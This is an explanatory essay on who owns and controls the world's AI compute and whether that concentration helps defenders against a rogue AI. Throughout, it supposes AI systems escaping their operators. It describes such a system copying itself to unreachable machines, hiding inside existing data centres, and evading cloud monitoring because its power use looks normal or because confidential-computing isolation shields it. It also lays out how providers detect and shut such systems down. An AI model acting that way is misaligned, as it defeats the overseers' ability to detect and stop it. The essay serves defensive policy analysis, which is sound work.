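# Concentrated AI Compute: Help Against a Rogue AI or Single Point of Failure?

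## What are frontier compute, hyperscalers and a rogue AI?

AI compute is the capacity of the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the five technology companies with the most compute owned 71% of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Frontier compute is the part of the supply that the developers of the most capable models use.

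People who worry about a rogue AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its operators did not authorise and that they cannot readily stop, disagree about whether this concentration helps. Some think it does, because a few law-abiding companies holding most of the chips could use far more compute against such a system than it could gather for itself, and could shut it out of their data centres. Others worry that an AI that broke into one of these companies, or was already running inside one, could gain a large block of chips at once, and the defenders would lose those chips. Both groups can accept the same ownership figures, because they disagree mostly about who would control the chips in an emergency.

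### AI chips, training and running

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the computation in a modern AI model. The leading examples in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* are the Hopper and Blackwell chips of the American company Nvidia, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, cost about $34,000 when it was released in 2022, and one chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts. Frontier projects link tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres.

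A finished model, by contrast, is a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy easily. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases much of its case for governing AI through compute on this difference. Outsiders can detect and count hardware, and its owner can keep people away from it, but nobody can reliably do this with data or a leaked model. An AI that copied its own file elsewhere would still have to find chips there to run on.

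During training, chips process vast amounts of text, images and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but a developer may then serve millions of people with the model, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference took up most AI compute. The split is more even at the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used roughly half its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half for inference.

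Inference takes roughly the compute needed to run one copy of the model multiplied by the number of copies. A company with ten times the chips can therefore run about ten times as many copies of the same model. It can also spread each copy over more chips to get faster answers, but the chips then sit idle more of the time.

More chips also allow more experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that the run that produces a named model follows a long search, in which the developer tests ideas at various scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with the equivalent of one million H100s could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs as large as the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

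Once trained, an AI needs far fewer chips to run than it took to train it. But a single copy on a few machines can do far less than a hundred thousand copies, so the amount of compute a rogue AI could reach affects how much it could do, even if no practical limit on chips could stop it from running at all.

### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

AI chips differ so much in speed that a bare count of them says little. Researchers therefore convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), with the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, as the yardstick:

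H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

An 8-bit operation is a calculation on numbers stored in eight binary digits. The format is imprecise, but developers now use it widely both to train models and to run them. For chips that don't support it, the conversion to H100 equivalents (H100e) uses 16-bit operations instead. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so Epoch AI counts one million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 peaks at 1,299 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so one million Trainium2 chips count as about 656,000 H100e.

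Epoch AI itself calls the H100e "an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper" in *AI Chip Sales*. A chip reaches its peak speed only when nothing holds it up, and in practice it often waits for data from its memory or for results from neighbouring chips. Two fleets with the same H100e can therefore do quite different amounts of work. How the operator arranges the chips also matters. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an Nvidia design in which one group of chips handles the part of inference that relies most on memory and another handles the part that relies most on arithmetic. This gets more work out of the chips without changing their peak speed.

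In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. A summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year on this measure, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A contest with a rogue AI would presumably involve much agentic work, so an H100e total may understate how much the newest fleets add to either side.

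An H100e total may also include chips that are not yet running. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but installation takes weeks or months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operating if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. For most of Epoch AI's sales estimates, the top of the range is roughly twice the bottom. H100e totals are therefore precise enough to show that one company has ten times as much compute as another, but not which of two nearly equal companies has more.

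### Hyperscalers, neoclouds and frontier developers

A hyperscaler is one of the largest data-centre companies. The 71% share covers five of them: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Some writers leave Oracle out, and Sastry and colleagues apply the term to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which dominate cloud computing, the business of renting out computers over the internet. Meta fits this narrower usage badly because it had no cloud division when Epoch AI compiled its ownership figures. It used its chips for its own products, mainly the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

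Neoclouds are smaller, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest, with 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity according to Epoch AI. There are dozens of others, including Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Microsoft rents some compute from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) applies the term both to the developers with the most compute and to those with less compute whose models are competitive worldwide, such as the leading Chinese laboratories. Its estimates so far cover five American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which SpaceX acquired). These five probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation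 systems, smaller developers' models, image and video generators, and scientific work, and could in principle be switched to other uses.

### Owning, using and controlling compute

A company can own a chip, use it, or control it, meaning it can stop or redirect what the chip is doing. A firm that runs its own software in its own data centre does all three. In a cloud, ownership, use and control are split between companies, and arguments about concentration go wrong when they treat a figure for one as a figure for another.

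OpenAI uses a great deal of compute, but Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and other suppliers own nearly all of the chips. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it used had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years before. From this, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill, $16.3 billion in 2025, gives a similar figure of 1.64 million. Because Epoch AI credits rented compute to the cloud company, OpenAI barely appears in ownership figures, although it may have been the largest user among the frontier developers.

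Google, by contrast, owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Its finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute served the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that Google's AI lab, DeepMind, accounted for 35% of the cloud half, mainly through business customers using its Gemini models, and 57% of the other half. That averages to 46%, or about 1.58 million H100e. Epoch says the estimate involves considerable guesswork, and DeepMind's share could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. Even at 67%, a third of Google's running compute served other uses, including outside customers such as Anthropic, a direct competitor.

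Control is harder to measure than either. A customer that rents chips normally decides which programs run on them, but the cloud company can still close the account or switch off the machines, so both companies can stop a job. A model's developer may not be one of them. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own machines, using compute that may equal as much as a quarter of what OpenAI rents. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has no operational control over that compute and cannot, for instance, use those chips for its own research.

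Control can also pass to another company without a sale. xAI was for some time the only large independent AI developer that owned most of the chips it used. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100e in Memphis, Tennessee. The deal gave Anthropic, a rival, the right to decide what xAI's chips compute.

An intruder who takes over the accounts a cloud company uses to manage its machines controls those machines without buying or renting anything, and the ownership figures don't change. A count of chips held by law-abiding companies therefore measures the defenders' strength only while those companies keep control of the chips.

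### Rogue AI and legitimate actors

An AI is rogue if it pursues aims that its operators did not authorise and they cannot readily stop it. The first condition excludes a model that merely makes mistakes and one that faithfully carries out a criminal's orders. A criminal with a powerful AI may be just as dangerous, but the adversary in that case is a person. The second condition excludes an AI agent that strays from its task until an engineer ends the session a minute later. "Readily" is a matter of degree, and a system may become rogue in stages, for example by copying itself to machines that its operators cannot reach.

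Sastry and colleagues count deliberate harm by a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those its developer intended, among the extreme risks of AI. Such a system doesn't need to break in anywhere to get its first chips, because its developer supplies them.

Legitimate actors, or defenders, are companies and governments that answer to law and would oppose a rogue AI. Which ones qualify is a disputed judgement. Sastry and colleagues show some of the difficulty when they define policymakers as "(ideally legitimate) authorities" and include decision-makers at AI companies alongside lawmakers and international coalitions. They also warn that governing AI through compute could itself concentrate power in too few hands. A government that uses AI to spy on its critics may well fight a rogue AI, but those critics would hardly call it legitimate. American and Chinese officials may not consider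 each other's companies legitimate.

The second half of the definition is a prediction that could be wrong. A company could answer to the law in every ordinary sense and still hesitate to shut down an AI that earns most of its revenue, or fail to notice in time that the AI had gone rogue. The label also applies to an organisation as a whole, which can deserve it even while an employee, or a model running on the organisation's chips, works against it.

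## Who holds the world's AI compute, and is the concentration growing?

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Use is still less concentrated than ownership, but the compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic has been growing faster than the world's total. If that continued, the two companies could be running most of the world's AI chips by about 2030, although several other companies would still own them.

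### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI uses chip designers' revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips they sold, and then divides those chips among buyers. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, regularly tells investors that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI combines financial and industry analysts' estimates of how that half is divided, and attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue through 2024 to Microsoft, 11% to Meta, and 8% each to Amazon and Google.

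Epoch AI then compares these shares with what the companies spent. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, for example, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's rapidly growing investment, which seems unlikely because Meta was spending heavily on AI that year. Epoch AI therefore raises Meta's share to about 13%. It also raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3% to 6%, because they pay less per chip than other customers.

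Other chips are easier to assign. Epoch AI credits all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon up to the end of 2025, and all Huawei chips to Chinese companies. It leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which it says are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's, so the true share of the five may be slightly higher. Epoch AI also defines ownership loosely, counting some data centres as xAI's even though outside investors own part of them.

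Epoch AI estimates that Google owns roughly 5 million H100e, with a 90% range of 4.25 to 5.85 million, and that Meta owns 2.31 million, with a 90% range of 1.87 to 2.84 million. Some of the uncertainty is common to all the companies. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI thinks, most of its customers own more than estimated, and their order may stay the same. Overlapping ranges therefore don't always mean that the smaller owner could be the larger one.

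Some reports give a lower share for the five hyperscalers. An Epoch AI newsletter put it at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. A data error probably explains the difference. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted about 1 million H100e twice because it hadn't subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its estimate for "other" owners. The five owned about 14.3 million H100e, which is 68% of the original total of 21 million and 71% of the corrected 20 million. Their share rose by seven or eight percentage points with or without the correction.

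### What has happened since the end of 2025

Epoch AI's ownership share stops at the end of 2025 because the next quarter's figures weren't final when it made the calculation. A lot of compute has been added since then. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's July 2026 count covered more than 60 large AI data centres, running or under construction, with a capacity of about 12 million H100e, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Taken at face value, these figures put the world total at about 44 million H100e, more than twice what chip designers had sold by the end of 2025.

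The evidence on who owns the new chips is mixed. In the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to its top five customers grew more slowly than its sales to other customers, and the top five's share of its data-centre revenue fell to slightly over half. Epoch AI estimates that share at 53% for the quarter, compared with more than 55% for the year as a whole, which is a small shift towards wider ownership.

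Hyperscalers' overall share of compute rises, however, when the supply of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips grows faster than that of Nvidia's chips, because hyperscalers own about 60% of Nvidia's chips but owned all the TPUs and Trainium chips through 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total and more than half of Google's TPU fleet at the end of 2025. Not all of these went to Google, since Anthropic has begun to buy TPUs directly.

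Concentration is also increasing in data centres generally, most of which don't hold AI chips. Computer Weekly's *Hyperscaler datacentres set to dominate by 2031* cites the market research firm Synergy Research Group, which found that hyperscalers operated 48% of the world's data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and expects them to operate 67% by 2031. The rest belongs to companies that run their own data centres and to firms that rent out space in shared ones. AI compute was already more concentrated in 2025 than Synergy expects data-centre capacity to be in 2031, although Synergy may count more companies as hyperscalers than Epoch AI does.

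### How concentrated is 71%?

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of every owner's percentage share. A single owner with 100% gives 10,000, and ten owners with 10% each give 1,000. Squaring means that large owners count for much more than small ones. These are rounded estimates for the largest owners of AI compute at the end of 2025:

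| Owner | Million H100e | Share of 20 million | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.8% | 8 |
| Total | 15.7 | 78.5% | 1,270 |

The other 21.5% belongs to many smaller owners, including Chinese companies that together hold just over 5%. If no smaller owner has more than 2%, they add at most 43 points, which puts the index at about 1,250 to 1,300. The result depends most on the estimate of Google's share, and varying that estimate across its range moves the index between roughly 1,200 and 1,400.

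Under the 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The Justice Department describes markets between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated. Under the previous guidelines, from 2010, a market below 1,500 was unconcentrated. By either standard, the ownership of AI compute is far from a monopoly. Eight owners of equal size would produce an index of 1,250.

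Regulators designed these cut-offs to judge whether companies could raise prices, so the cut-offs don't show how much risk a given level of concentration creates. But the index does mean that if someone picks one of the world's AI chips at random, its owner will on average own about 12.5% of all the chips. An attacker who was equally likely to get into any chip, and who then took over all of its owner's chips, would on average gain about an eighth of the world's AI compute.

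This assumes that the owners can only fail separately. If an attacker could exploit the same flaw at both Google and Microsoft, it would make sense to count them as one owner, and the index would rise by 875 points to more than 2,100. All five hyperscalers are also American, and Epoch AI's customs data suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

### Who uses the compute

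In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five frontier developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Developer | Million H100e | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
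| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The quality of the evidence varies a lot. SpaceXAI's range is narrow because SpaceX, as a listed company, has published details of its data centres. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher figure of 635,000. Anthropic's figure starts from a memo that OpenAI, its main competitor, wrote for investors, which put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI, but its 2025 cloud bill was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or that it pays less because it uses cheaper TPU and Trainium chips.

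Meta's chips are hard to divide between its AI lab and its advertising business. Epoch AI guesses that the lab got 52% of those running, but the share could be anywhere from 33% to 81%.

The five developers' figures total 6.1 million H100e. If installation took one quarter, that is 38% of the 16 million H100e running worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that including the compute cloud providers use to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would add at most five percentage points. If installation took two quarters, the world total was lower, but Google's and Meta's labs would also have had fewer working chips. Recalculating the share with Epoch AI's figures for the longer delay gives about 47%.

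A large part of the gap comes from the companies that own the most. About 1.8 million of Google's running H100e served something other than DeepMind. Meta used perhaps 0.8 million outside its AI lab, mainly to support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year. The companies earn a lot from these uses, so they have reason to keep the chips there, but in an emergency they could probably reassign them faster than anyone could build new data centres.

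### Could two developers end up using most of it?

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, and both have been gaining. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its H100e in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. In a simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that two leading developers start with a 20% share and keep growing at these rates. Each year their share grows by a factor of 4 ÷ 3, or 1.33:

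share after *t* years = 20% × 1.33^*t*

This gives a share of 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. The share doubles in about two and a half years. If the two developers had 40% each after five years, the Herfindahl index for use would be at least 3,200, far above the 1,800 at which US regulators call a market highly concentrated.

Epoch AI calls this illustration naive, and at least one of its inputs already looks too high. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates that quarterly compute sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slower than the tripling the illustration assumes. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

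But the developers may slow down as well. OpenAI has forecast a capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If it reaches 12 gigawatts by the end of that year, its power would grow 2.5-fold annually instead of threefold. Newer chips do more work per watt, which in the past raised OpenAI's compute by roughly another third a year, so its H100e would grow about 3.3-fold. With the world's total growing 2.5-fold, the share would again rise by a factor of about 1.33 a year, even though both growth rates had fallen.

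The spending required is a stronger objection. Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1% of world output. Once two developers used most of the world's compute, their compute could grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI thinks keeping up fourfold growth at that point would require spending to more than double every year, which would be feasible only if AI had sharply accelerated economic growth. To reach that point, the two developers would also have to outbid everyone else for chips. Prices per chip-hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

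So far they have had the revenue to do it. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025. On these figures, a combined share of a third or more by the end of 2027 seems plausible to me, but 80% would require several more years of unusually fast growth.

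### What could spread ownership

Several developments could put more compute outside the five hyperscalers. In a contest with a rogue AI, they matter mainly if they add independent holders, meaning organisations that own chips and decide for themselves what the chips do. A company that buys chips and rents them to OpenAI or Anthropic only gives the same developers another supplier. That still helps if an intruder breaks into one cloud, because the chips the developer rents elsewhere are unaffected. It helps much less if the problem is the developer's own AI, which may be running in every supplier's data centres.

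Neoclouds mostly rent their chips to other companies. CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including chips not yet installed, and has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. Its running fleet roughly tripled in 2025, about as fast as the world's supply grew. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of its 2025 revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, its two largest customers, probably Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 65%. Meta and Anthropic have also signed contracts with CoreWeave. The smaller neoclouds may have more varied customers, but Synergy puts the whole group at only 2.5% of the cloud market.

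Sovereign AI programmes are more likely to add independent holders. Nvidia uses this term for projects that governments outside the United States support to build up their own countries' AI capacity. It made about 15% of its data-centre revenue from them in 2025. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of that year, most of them during 2025, so 15% of the year's sales would be over a million, more than CoreWeave owned. Nvidia names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main locations. But companies own most of these projects, many of them neoclouds. A government that sponsored a data centre doesn't necessarily have the right to take it over in an emergency, and some of the capacity may end up with the same American developers.

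The large projects in the Gulf have closer ties to those developers. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The project would add one more company to those OpenAI rents data centers from. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, holds about 864 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio the full Abu Dhabi cluster would hold about 860,000 H100e, and its first phase of 200 megawatts would hold about 170,000.

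HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, is more plausibly a new holder. It announced in 2025 that it would buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years. But it also agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI, so a good part of its capacity could serve a developer already in the table above. Gulf sites are also more exposed to military strikes than American ones.

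Europe's public plans would add more independence but not much compute. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories", funded jointly by public bodies and private investors, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If all five used chips like Nvidia's GB200, at about 2.5 H100e each, they would have roughly 1.3 million H100e in total. That is about 3% of the world total that Liang's figures imply for July 2026, and the share would be smaller by the time the sites were running.

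Developers that buy their own chips become new owners of compute. Broadcom reported that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the one gigawatt planned for 2026 would take about 600,000 chips, which is nearly 1.4 million H100e and more than Oracle's fleet at the end of 2025. Klein (2026) goes further in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, writing that the labs "are becoming hyperscalers".

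This would lower the hyperscalers' share of ownership, but it wouldn't increase the number of companies that run frontier models. It might also remove a safeguard, because no cloud company could then switch off the developer's machines if its AI got out of control. It's unclear how far that applies to Anthropic, because another company, Fluidstack, is developing a data centre that appears to be part of the deal, and its ownership is complicated.

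SpaceX has moved from using its own chips to renting them out. In May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone added roughly a quarter to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Even Google, which owns more AI compute than any other company, agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month starting in October 2026. The AI developer Reflection also signed a contract with SpaceX, for $150 million a month.

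SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, and Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 alone to reach about 1.8 million by early 2027. About 1.1 million of the mid-2026 total remained for SpaceX's own lab after the Anthropic deal. The rentals don't change SpaceX's share of ownership, but they shift compute from its lab, the smallest of the five developers, to two larger ones. SpaceX used nearly all of its compute itself until 2026, and now rents to the same developers that other compute owners supply.

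## How could a concentrated fleet help defenders?

The case for concentration has four steps:

1. More compute lets AI systems do more work and, up to a point, better work.
2. Legitimate actors hold most of the world's compute.
3. A few large holders are easier to secure, watch and direct than many small ones.
4. Defenders can therefore do far more AI work than a rogue AI, and can deny it the chips it would need to catch up.

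The ownership figures support the second step as long as the owners keep control. Most of the evidence for the other steps comes from research on regulating AI companies, which is mainly about developers that break rules. Some of this evidence applies to a rogue AI better than the rest.

### What more chips buy

The number of model copies a company can run rises in proportion to its chips, but the quality of the models it can train rises more slowly. Sastry and colleagues describe scaling laws under which a language model's error in predicting the next word falls as a power of the compute used in training. This means each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by roughly the same fraction.

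More compute also improves a trained model's answers, because the model can reason for longer or try several solutions and pick one. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model that beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. A rogue AI could make up for being a weaker model in the same way, but it would need more chips, and defenders with plenty of chips could do the same with a better model.

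The defenders' advantage depends heavily on how much compute the rogue AI controls. Suppose it has 20,000 H100e, the size of one Amazon supercomputer that Sastry and colleagues mention. The five frontier developers in Epoch AI's estimates used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly 300 times as much. They could outnumber the rogue AI ten to one with 3% of their chips. If it controlled 200,000 H100e, they would need a third of their chips to reach the same ratio.

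That matters because the chips are already busy. Google's rental deal with SpaceX works out to about $8,400 per chip a month. At that price, taking 100,000 similar chips off paying work for a month would cost their owner about $840 million. Everyone would share the benefit, so each company has some reason to wait for another to act. Buying more chips wouldn't help in an emergency, since Sastry and colleagues report that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders.

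Chips that a company has rented out are harder to reassign than those it uses itself, because it would have to break a contract or persuade the customer. Cloud providers sell some capacity at a discount in exchange for the right to take it back at short notice, and similar terms in larger contracts would give defenders a reserve. Without such terms, defenders could use much less compute in the first days than they own.

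### Reaching new capabilities first

Large holders may also have time to prepare. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) models what happens as better chips and algorithms make training cheaper. More people can afford to train a model of a given quality (the access effect), and the largest spenders can train even better models (the performance effect). A dangerous capability will therefore usually appear first in the models of a few large developers and spread later.

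If budgets stay constant and everyone benefits equally from cheaper training, as the model assumes, a rough formula gives the length of the head start:

head start in years = log(*R*) ÷ log(*g*)

Here *R* is the ratio of the leader's training spending to its rival's, and *g* is the factor by which the cost of a given performance falls each year. Pilz and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. That makes *g* about 3.2. At that rate, a developer that outspends a rival ten to one would be two years ahead, and a hundred-to-one advantage would put it four years ahead.

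Real head starts are probably shorter. The model assumes that everyone uses only the AI they trained themselves, but a developer may publish its AI's weights or a thief may copy them. The head start helps against a rogue AI that someone builds later with less money, but not against a frontier model that has gone rogue, because that model already has the newest capabilities.

When defenders do get a head start, its clearest use is in cybersecurity. According to Goemans and colleagues, Google's Big Sleep was the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. A company that finds such flaws first can repair them before an attacker has a comparable tool. But the same paper lists several outside groups that have since built systems for finding flaws, so the advantage may not last long.

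Pilz and colleagues add that even if model quality levelled off and smaller developers caught up, large holders could still defend by running more or faster copies of their models. This works only where extra effort favours the defender. They cite a review by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe of how attack and defence scale with investment. It found wide variation among military examples and concluded that missiles probably favour the attacker. Biology may be similar, since even a very good protein-structure AI may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed by a somewhat weaker one. A hundredfold compute advantage could therefore be decisive in finding software flaws but count for little against an engineered disease.

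### Why chips are easier to control than models

Even if defenders can't always outwork a rogue AI, they may be able to limit its growth. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or trained models. They wrote with regulators in mind, but each reason also affects what compute a rogue AI could get.

Large amounts of compute are detectable because they use so much power. The Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting its cooling, storage and networking. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres in the world had more than 100 megawatts in 2023. An AI could hardly build a site like that in secret, although it might hide inside an existing one.

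Compute is also excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. And because a chip can do only so much work at once, any work a rogue AI does on it displaces someone else's. Sastry and colleagues say that hackers who get into a company's chips "can easily be expelled once their intrusion is detected", and suggest watching energy and compute use for signs of them. Detection would be harder if the rogue AI were a model its developer had deployed, because that model is supposed to be using the chips and its power use would look normal.

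Compute is quantifiable because people can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. A cloud company that knows how many chips a customer has used, and for how long, can estimate an upper limit on what that customer's AI has done. It can't make a similar estimate for ideas or talent.

Finally, the concentrated supply chain would help defenders. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. New suppliers would need years and billions of dollars, so a rogue AI couldn't set up its own source of advanced chips in a short contest. It would have to rent, buy or steal them from the existing stock, most of which the defenders own.

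These reasons are weaker at small scale. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a large model may take only a few dozen chips, which could fit in an ordinary building. Even training is becoming harder to spot. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) calculates that about $31 million of hardware, spread over small sites, could reach the training scale at which EU law imposes extra duties.

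### What a cloud company can do

Cloud companies are in a good position to apply this control because they already run the machines. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose four roles for them and judge how feasible each one is with current technology:

| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Guards buildings, hardware and networks, and keeps customers apart | Good enough against opportunistic attackers but not against well-resourced experts |
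| Record keeper | Stores data on who rented which chips and how heavily they used them | High, since providers already do much of this for billing |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are, what kind of work they run and how much compute it takes | Likely for large jobs, but not for the details of code or data |
| Enforcer | Slows, limits or ends a customer's access | High for a whole account, but not for one model unless the provider can see code or data |

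The provider's role as securer most directly supports the claim that compute is safer with fewer holders. When several AI developers use one cloud, they share security that few of them could afford alone. But Heim and colleagues consider the usual protections "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed hackers, and a highly capable AI might be at least as hard to defend against. They also point out that the provider secures only part of the system. Customers remain responsible for their own staff, passwords and software.

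The other roles depend on what the provider can see. It knows the customer's name and payment details, the number of chips rented and the hours used. It can also measure how much power the machines draw, how much data passes between them and, in some clouds, how hard each chip is working. It normally can't see the customer's code, data or model.

These outside measurements can help show what kind of job a customer is running. A large training run, for example, keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanges little data with the internet. Heim and colleagues cite researchers whose software, trained on a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs, could tell apart ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves under controlled conditions, and a 5% error rate might be too high if every mistake meant reporting an innocent customer.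 A customer could also disguise a job, though this would probably slow it down.

A rogue AI poses a harder problem because it would mostly be running rather than training. Measurements might show that an account was doing a lot of inference, but a popular chatbot does too. Goemans and colleagues suggest looking for unusual surges in compute use, such as from someone searching huge amounts of code for flaws, but doubt that these surges would stand out for long as ordinary customers also use more compute.

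A provider that suspects one model among many in a developer's account can shut down the account, but it can't pick out the model without the developer's help. Closing the account of a company like OpenAI would cut off millions of people who had nothing to do with the problem, so the provider would want to be very sure of its suspicion first. A cooperating developer can identify the model, which makes the provider's ability to switch off machines much more useful.

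### Privacy and encryption

A cloud company could learn more by inspecting its customers' work, but contracts and privacy laws restrict this, and customers have good reasons to object. Heim and colleagues think the problem is manageable for frontier AI because the relevant customers are a few large companies, and laws such as the EU's GDPR protect individuals' personal data much more strictly than information about companies.

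Goemans and colleagues are more doubtful. They note that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, considered identity checks by cloud companies incompatible with other rules, including privacy rules. Monitoring content is easier when customers use a model hosted by the cloud company, because software could scan requests and keep only those that look like a specific kind of misuse. The provider can't do this when a customer rents bare machines and runs its own model. Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable, even with better technology.

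One possible solution is confidential computing, in which hardware isolates a program so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The hardware can also certify facts about the program, so a customer could prove that it was running an approved model without revealing anything else. This could help defenders if a cloud required such proofs for large jobs, since it could then refuse any job without one. But a rogue AI could use the isolation to hide if the cloud offered it without requiring proofs.

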